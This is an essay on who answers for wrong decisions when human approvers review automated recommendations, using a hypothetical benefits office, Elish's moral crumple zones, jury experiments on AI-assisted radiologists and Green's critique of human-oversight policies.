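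Protection from retaliation addresses only some of the reasons people don't challenge weak evidence. It doesn't help an approver who has reported a name-matching fault three times and heard nothing back. She needs a reply, even if she is only told that the provider will fix the software in March and that she should hold any file without a date of birth until then. Making challenge a duty may also ease the social pressure to stay quiet, since a colleague who has to ask about the source of every recommendation involving a shared name is less likely to seem difficult when she does.

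### Whether assigned dissent works

Some organisations appoint a devil's advocate, someone who argues against a proposal whatever they think of it. In a 1986 experiment with business students, Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan found that groups using a devil's advocate made better recommendations than groups that sought consensus. But the consensus groups were happier with their decisions, which may be why organisations don't use the technique more.

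Genuine disagreement appears to work better than a devil's advocate. Groups tend to look for information that supports the option they already prefer. In a study published in 2002, Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey had 201 employees and managers make a business decision in groups of three, and found that this bias fell more when members really favoured different options than when the group had a devil's advocate. In a 2001 experiment, Nemeth, Brown and Rogers also found that a sincere dissenter prompted more original thinking than someone playing the part, perhaps because people can discount an objection they know the speaker had to make.

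These were short experiments in which groups discussed one decision, so the conditions differ from those of an approver working alone through a queue of files. They do suggest that a duty to challenge should not be a duty to object. If the manager required five objections a day from each approver, approvers would object to sound recommendations to meet the quota. She should instead require them to test the evidence, and accept "the National Insurance number matches" as a good result.

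The office can also get real disagreement, without anyone having to invent an objection, from the colleague who independently investigates a sample of each approver's files, especially if the sample includes many shared-name files. When the colleague and the approver reach different conclusions, they compare what each relied on before either changes her mind.

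## Who answers when a condition was missing

An independent colleague can check only a sample of files, so some wrong recommendations will still get through. When the benefits office stops the payment of a woman who earned nothing, the approver's name is on the decision, so the approver's manager, the tribunal and any journalist who covers the story will probably question the approver first. But if the approver lacked the knowledge, authority, time or competence to find the mistake, someone else may be more responsible for it.

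### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone takes the force of a crash to protect the driver. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares this to accidents in which the person nearest to an automated system takes the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the system's reputation.

One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. Maintenance workers clearing a clogged pipe accidentally cut off a supply of cooling water, and the reactor shut down automatically. A relief valve then jammed open and water drained away. The control room had no direct display of the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and switched off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks the Los Angeles Times blamed human error in a front-page headline.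 The operators had made the accident worse, but they had acted on bad information, and managers had known about the clogging for weeks without shutting the reactor down.

In 2009 Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, so the autopilot handed control to the pilots. One of them pulled the nose up, the aircraft stalled, and he did not point the nose down, which is the only way to end a stall. Elish accepts that the pilots should have had enough knowledge and time to recover. But the two junior pilots had done most of their flying in aircraft that pilots mainly monitor, and the stall warning misled them by stopping when the nose was extremely high and sounding again whenever a pilot correctly lowered it. Airbus knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, but not yet on this aircraft.

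The hardest of Elish's cases is the self-driving Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. The software had misclassified the pedestrian, and the car's built-in emergency braking was off because Uber's software was driving. Within days the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and did not rule out charging the safety driver. Prosecutors later decided not to charge Uber, and in 2023 the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. Federal investigators found that she had been looking at her phone, so she was partly to blame, but they also criticised Uber's supervision of its drivers and its weak precautions against the inattention that such a job encourages. Uber had earlier cut the crew of each car from two people to one.

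Operators don't always take the blame. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a computerised radiation machine, gave several patients massive overdoses while its screen showed that they had received none. Press reports blamed the computer. The technicians had no way of knowing about the fault, and investigators had already traced it to the manufacturer by the time the story became public, nearly two years later. Elish suggests that moral crumple zones tend to form soon after a highly publicised accident. If so, a tribunal or employer that waits for the logs before blaming anyone will probably be fairer.

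Elish studied how the press and public saw a few accidents, not who was legally liable for them, and so few cases can't show how common the pattern is. But other writers see it in ordinary work. *Unsafe at any AUC*, for example, describes a 2026 paper's medical chatbot, which recommends an unsuitable medicine, and a nurse who takes the blame for not catching it.

### Experiments on blame

Researchers can vary one detail of a case and see who gets the blame. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors in two invented lawsuits. In one, a radiologist had missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. In the other, a radiologist had missed an abnormality in the chest of a patient who later died. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of five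 versions, which differed in whether the radiologist used AI, whether the AI found the abnormality, and whether participants learned its error rates. These are the figures Brown gives for the brain case:

| Version | Participants who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No AI | Just over 56% |
| The AI missed the bleed too | 50% |
| The AI missed it too, and participants knew how often its all-clears were wrong | About 33% |
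| The AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

The radiologist made the same mistake every time. Some of the extra blame in the last row is reasonable, because a doctor who ignores a warning has had a chance to look again. How much is reasonable depends on the quality of the warning, since a system that flags nearly every scan gives her little reason to doubt herself. Michael Bernstein, the lead author, suspects that people think of AI as magic that gets everything right.

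In a follow-up by some of the same researchers, the radiologist read the scan either once, after seeing the AI's flag, or twice, before and after seeing it. The AI always flagged the scan and the radiologist always missed the bleed. According to *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 106 of 142 participants (74.7%) sided with the patient when she had read the scan once, compared with 74 of 140 (52.9%) when she had read it twice. The experiment can't separate the effect of reading twice from that of reading before seeing the flag. In Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, a co-author, Grayson Baird, warns that doctors have an incentive never to disagree with AI, because if they disagree and are wrong, it will be used against them. Patients then undergo unnecessary tests.

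People may even blame a doctor more for giving the usual treatment if an AI system advised against it. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated an American experiment from *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021). Participants read about a cancer patient harmed by her chemotherapy dose and rated how reasonable the doctor's decision was, from 1 to 7. American adults rated the decision to use the standard dose 5.45 on average when the AI had recommended it and 5.03 when the AI had advised against it. German physicians, whose colleagues advise courts in such cases, gave average ratings of 6.03 and 5.79, a difference that could be due to chance.

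These studies asked about one doctor at a time. Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, asked about 1,800 people to judge two-member teams that had made a harmful mistake in processing bank loans, such as discriminating against applicants. The story didn't indicate which member was at fault. Participants assigned the human 7 to 14 points more responsibility on a 100-point scale when her teammate was an AI system than when it was a person, even when they imagined being that human. The researchers attribute this difference to a belief that AI has less freedom to act.

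Participants in those studies could not blame the bank or the software company, which probably matters. In another experiment, reported in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), people rated a developer as well as a human and an AI system, and on average blamed the developer most. Blame and punishment can also differ. *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025) reports that people held a decision-maker slightly more responsible for following an AI's advice than a person's, but did not punish her more for it.

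All of this concerns brief invented cases, and a real jury would hear much more. Still, an inquiry limited to whether the approver or the software failed excludes the manager from the start.

### When a missing condition excuses

A missing condition excuses only the mistakes it explains. Lack of time explains why an approver with 54 seconds missed the stranger's date of birth if it was in a record that takes three minutes to open, but not if both dates were side by side on her first screen. The fair comparison is with a careful colleague working under the same conditions.

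Suppose that out of every 100 wrong recommendations, approvers with 12 minutes a file catch 60. Careful approvers with 54 seconds catch ten, and this approver, also with 54 seconds, catches four. She lets 96 mistakes through:

- 6 that a careful colleague would have caught in the same time, for which she should answer;
- 50 that a careful colleague would have caught only with 12 minutes, for which whoever set the workload should answer;
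- 40 that would have got past a proper review, for which the people who built the system and chose to rely on it should answer.

These figures divide the mistakes into groups but don't measure how much blame anyone deserves. A manager who set the workload despite warnings deserves more blame than one who inherited it last week. A tribunal also can't tell from the figures which group a particular file belongs to, though it often can from the file itself.

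### Culpable ignorance

A missing condition doesn't excuse an approver who is at fault for its absence. When the missing condition is knowledge, philosophers call this culpable ignorance. In a 1983 paper of that name, Holly Smith imagines a doctor who unknowingly damages a premature baby's eyes by giving it too much oxygen. He should have known of the danger, but he hadn't read the journal article that would have warned him.

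It is harder to say what he is to blame for. A second doctor who skipped the same article but never treated a premature baby was just as negligent and harmed nobody. Some philosophers therefore blame both doctors equally, for not reading it, while others also blame the first for the damage. An employer can avoid taking sides by giving all approvers who skip training the same discipline, whether or not they later receive a bad file.

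The simplest kind of culpable ignorance is failing to ask. If the screen says "matched by name only" and the approver doesn't know what that means, she can ask the person at the next desk. An English case, *Wilsher v Essex Area Health Authority*, shows how much asking can count. A junior doctor put a catheter into a premature baby's vein instead of an artery, so the oxygen readings were wrong and staff gave the baby too much. In 1986 the Court of Appeal refused to lower the legal standard for inexperience. But the junior had asked a more senior doctor to check his work, and the court held that this was enough. The senior doctor, who had missed the mistake, was negligent. (The House of Lords later ordered a new trial on whether the oxygen had caused the baby's blindness.)

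Asking has to be a realistic option, though. An approver who is reprimanded for each question, or who asked last month and got no answer, has a much better excuse for staying quiet.

An approver may also accept a role she knows she isn't competent to fill. American engineers are not allowed to take on work outside their competence, but they can usually find other clients. Someone whose office moves her from the post room to benefits decisions may lose her job if she refuses. If she tells her manager that she has never assessed a claim, and the manager appoints her anyway, the manager should answer for her lack of competence. She shares the fault if she says nothing because the new job pays better.

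She has the weakest excuse if she hid her lack of skill, for example by inventing five years' experience. Her lie kept the manager from knowing that he needed to appoint someone else. He may still have to explain why he relied on her word, since a test with ten known mistakes would have exposed her. An approver who catches 60% of mistakes would miss all ten only about once in 10,000 tests.

### One stopped payment, four missing conditions

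In each version of the case below, the office wrongly stops the same woman's payment because of a stranger's earnings, and the approver has three of the four conditions.

| Missing | What happened | Who answers for the missing condition | What could make the approver answer too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | The screen gave no sign that the software had matched the earnings by name alone. The provider knew about the fault and told nobody. | The provider | She noticed something odd and didn't ask |
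| Authority | She chose to continue the payment, but the software stopped it overnight. | Whoever configured the software to ignore overrides | She knew that this happened and never reported it |
| Time | She had 54 seconds, and opening the record takes three minutes. | The manager who set the workload | She wrote that she had checked the record |
| Competence | She opened the record but had never learned how to check whose it was. | The manager who appointed her without a test | She had invented her experience |

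The office owes the claimant an explanation and her money in all four versions. The third column lists who must answer to the office or within it, and one extra fact can change the entry. If the provider had warned the office about name matching and the manager hadn't told the approvers, the manager would answer for the approvers' lack of knowledge. If the manager had asked for 62 more approvers and the head of the office had refused, the head would answer for the lack of time.

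The approver with no authority has the clearest excuse, because she made the right decision and the software reversed it. The approver with no time has a weaker one, because she approved a file she knew she hadn't read and could have said so. But the manager could work out the 54 seconds as easily as she could, so her silence concealed nothing. A false note that she had checked the record would, however, mislead the tribunal and make the workload look manageable.

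### Accountability follows control

In each version, the person who answers is the one who could have supplied the missing condition and knew, or should have known, that it was missing. The people who shaped the approver's job are judged by the same test of knowledge and control as the approver herself.

A warning can therefore move accountability from one person to another. Suppose an approver reports on 3 March that the software is matching earnings by name alone, and the manager does nothing. The manager may have a good excuse for wrong matches in February, but not for those in April. The approver has a good excuse for the April matches if she was told to carry on and had no way to identify the affected files.

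Managers also need the four conditions before they can be held accountable. A manager who can't hire, reduce the number of cases or switch off the software has little more control than the approvers, so the same question arises about whoever withheld those powers. This can continue up to the minister. Sometimes nobody along the way will have done anything blameworthy, but the office still answers to the claimant.

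*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) describes a case in which the people with the most control blamed those with the least. Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man after facial recognition software matched him to a crime. The companies behind the software blamed the officers' investigation, and the police chief later called it "sloppy, sloppy investigative work" and said facial recognition hadn't failed. Green reports that the chief had himself said the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green concludes that the chief and the companies should answer for the arrest.

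He is right about the decision to use such a system, but the officers may have had considerable control too. An investigator who knows that a match is usually wrong has good reason to look for other evidence before arresting anyone. If the officers knew the error rate and had time to investigate, they should answer for the arrest, and the chief should answer for giving them the software. If nobody had told them the error rate, the chief bears more of the fault.

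### The problem of many hands

When accountability moves beyond the approver to the manager, the head of the office and the provider, each of the four can blame the others. The political theorist Dennis Thompson named this the problem of many hands in 1980. Helen Nissenbaum applied it to computing in 1996, using the case of the Therac-25, which involved so many programmers and executives that it was hard to see who was responsible.

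But holding one more person accountable doesn't make anyone else less accountable. If a thief needs two doors open and two people each leave one unlocked, neither is less at fault because of the other. The manager has to explain the workload to the head of the office whether or not the approver has to explain why she missed an obvious date. The danger comes from giving several people the same vague duty, such as "ensuring accuracy". It is much smaller if each has her own duty and answers for it to a particular person.

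In a harder case, the provider's error rate is within the contract, the manager has kept the workload her predecessor set, the head has spent the budget sensibly, and the approvers are as careful as 54 seconds allows. Each can defend her own part, yet the office still makes nearly 100 wrong decisions a day. Somebody has to answer for how the parts fit together, and the office has to choose that person before anything goes wrong, because nobody will volunteer afterwards.

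### Deciding in advance who answers

British banks have had to make that choice since 2016 under the Senior Managers Regime, which now also covers insurers and most other regulated financial firms. Each senior manager has a written statement of her responsibilities. If the firm breaks a regulatory rule in her area, the regulator can penalise her personally if she didn't take the steps someone in her position could reasonably be expected to take. Parliament originally planned to make managers prove that they had taken reasonable steps, but it dropped this in 2016, so the regulator has to prove that a manager failed to take them.

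A person who relied on a supplier can also be held accountable in this way. In 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, and many of them lost access to their accounts. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined Carlos Abarca, TSB's former chief information officer, £81,620 under a conduct rule that also requires reasonable steps. He had accepted the supplier's assurances that it was ready without making sure that the bank tested them properly.

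A benefits office could copy the test. A manager who had timed a proper review, asked for enough staff and told the head what would happen without them would have taken reasonable steps, even if the office still made mistakes. A manager who had never asked how long a review takes would fail the test. But a standard of "reasonable" steps can lead managers to collect paperwork in their own defence, and regulators have brought few cases, so it is hard to tell how much the threat of enforcement changes what managers do.

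Any organisation can write down who does what without waiting for a law. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) suggests a table for drone swarms in emergencies, linking the swarm's actions to interface engineers, operators, commanders and organisations. In *Beyond the algorithm*, Agyei (2026) proposes allocating responsibilities across a clinical AI system's whole life, including who investigates incidents and who talks to patients.

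Assigning duties in writing can also create a moral crumple zone. US aviation rules have for decades made the pilot in command directly responsible for operating the aircraft, and Elish points out that this rule stayed the same while automation took over much of the control. A benefits office could likewise write "approver: accuracy of all decisions" in a document and consider the matter settled. Before anyone signs it, the office should check that each person has the power, information, time and training to carry out her duty.

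Green would require evidence before the office could rely on its approvers. He surveyed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and found none that required agencies to test beforehand how well people and the algorithm worked together. Under his proposal, an agency would first have to justify using the algorithm and run experiments, first with laypeople and then with practitioners, to show that its staff could oversee it. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan, much as departments in Cambridge, Massachusetts, need the city council's approval for surveillance technology. The agency would also have to keep monitoring how staff used the system.

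The benefits office could run a basic version of this test in a day by giving its five approvers 2,000 old files that include 100 known mistakes. If they caught ten of the mistakes, their true detection rate would probably be between 5% and 18%, and the office could no longer claim that human review protects claimants. Green thinks staff should not be immune when an agency skips this step, but their accountability should be "tempered" by whether anyone could reasonably have expected them to do the job.

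Green's proposal directly addresses the four conditions, since approvers who lack one will usually fail the test. But it covers only governments, and passing the test could give offices a new way to blame approvers. An office might pass when approvers have 12 minutes per file, raise the workload a year later and still tell the tribunal that its review process works. The approval should lapse when the workload, software or staff change substantially. The office would also need a named senior manager to notice that it had lapsed, so Green's test works better with something like the bankers' regime than on its own.

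### Whether excuses reward ignorance

If ignorance excuses approvers, they have a reason to stay ignorant. An approver who never opens the earnings record can't know that it belongs to someone else, and one who skips the training can say nobody taught her to check.

In *Global-Tech v. SEB*, a 2011 patent case, the US Supreme Court treated a company as knowing a fact if it believed the fact was highly probable and deliberately avoided confirming it. Under that test, an approver who suspects that the name matching is unreliable, and stops opening records so that she won't have to deal with it, would count as knowing. An approver who is merely lazy would not, but she would still have failed in her duty to check the evidence.

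The office can also make honesty safer by treating a report of a missing condition as a strong defence. An approver who writes "I have not had training on self-employed claimants" would then be better protected than one who hopes nobody will notice. If the manager already knows about the problem, as with the 54 seconds, the approver should have this defence without having to report it.

Managers have more to gain from ignorance than approvers do. An approver who avoids a record saves a few minutes, but a manager who never measures the error rate can save the cost of 62 more staff. If the office accepts "I didn't know" from managers but not from approvers, managers will soon avoid finding out.
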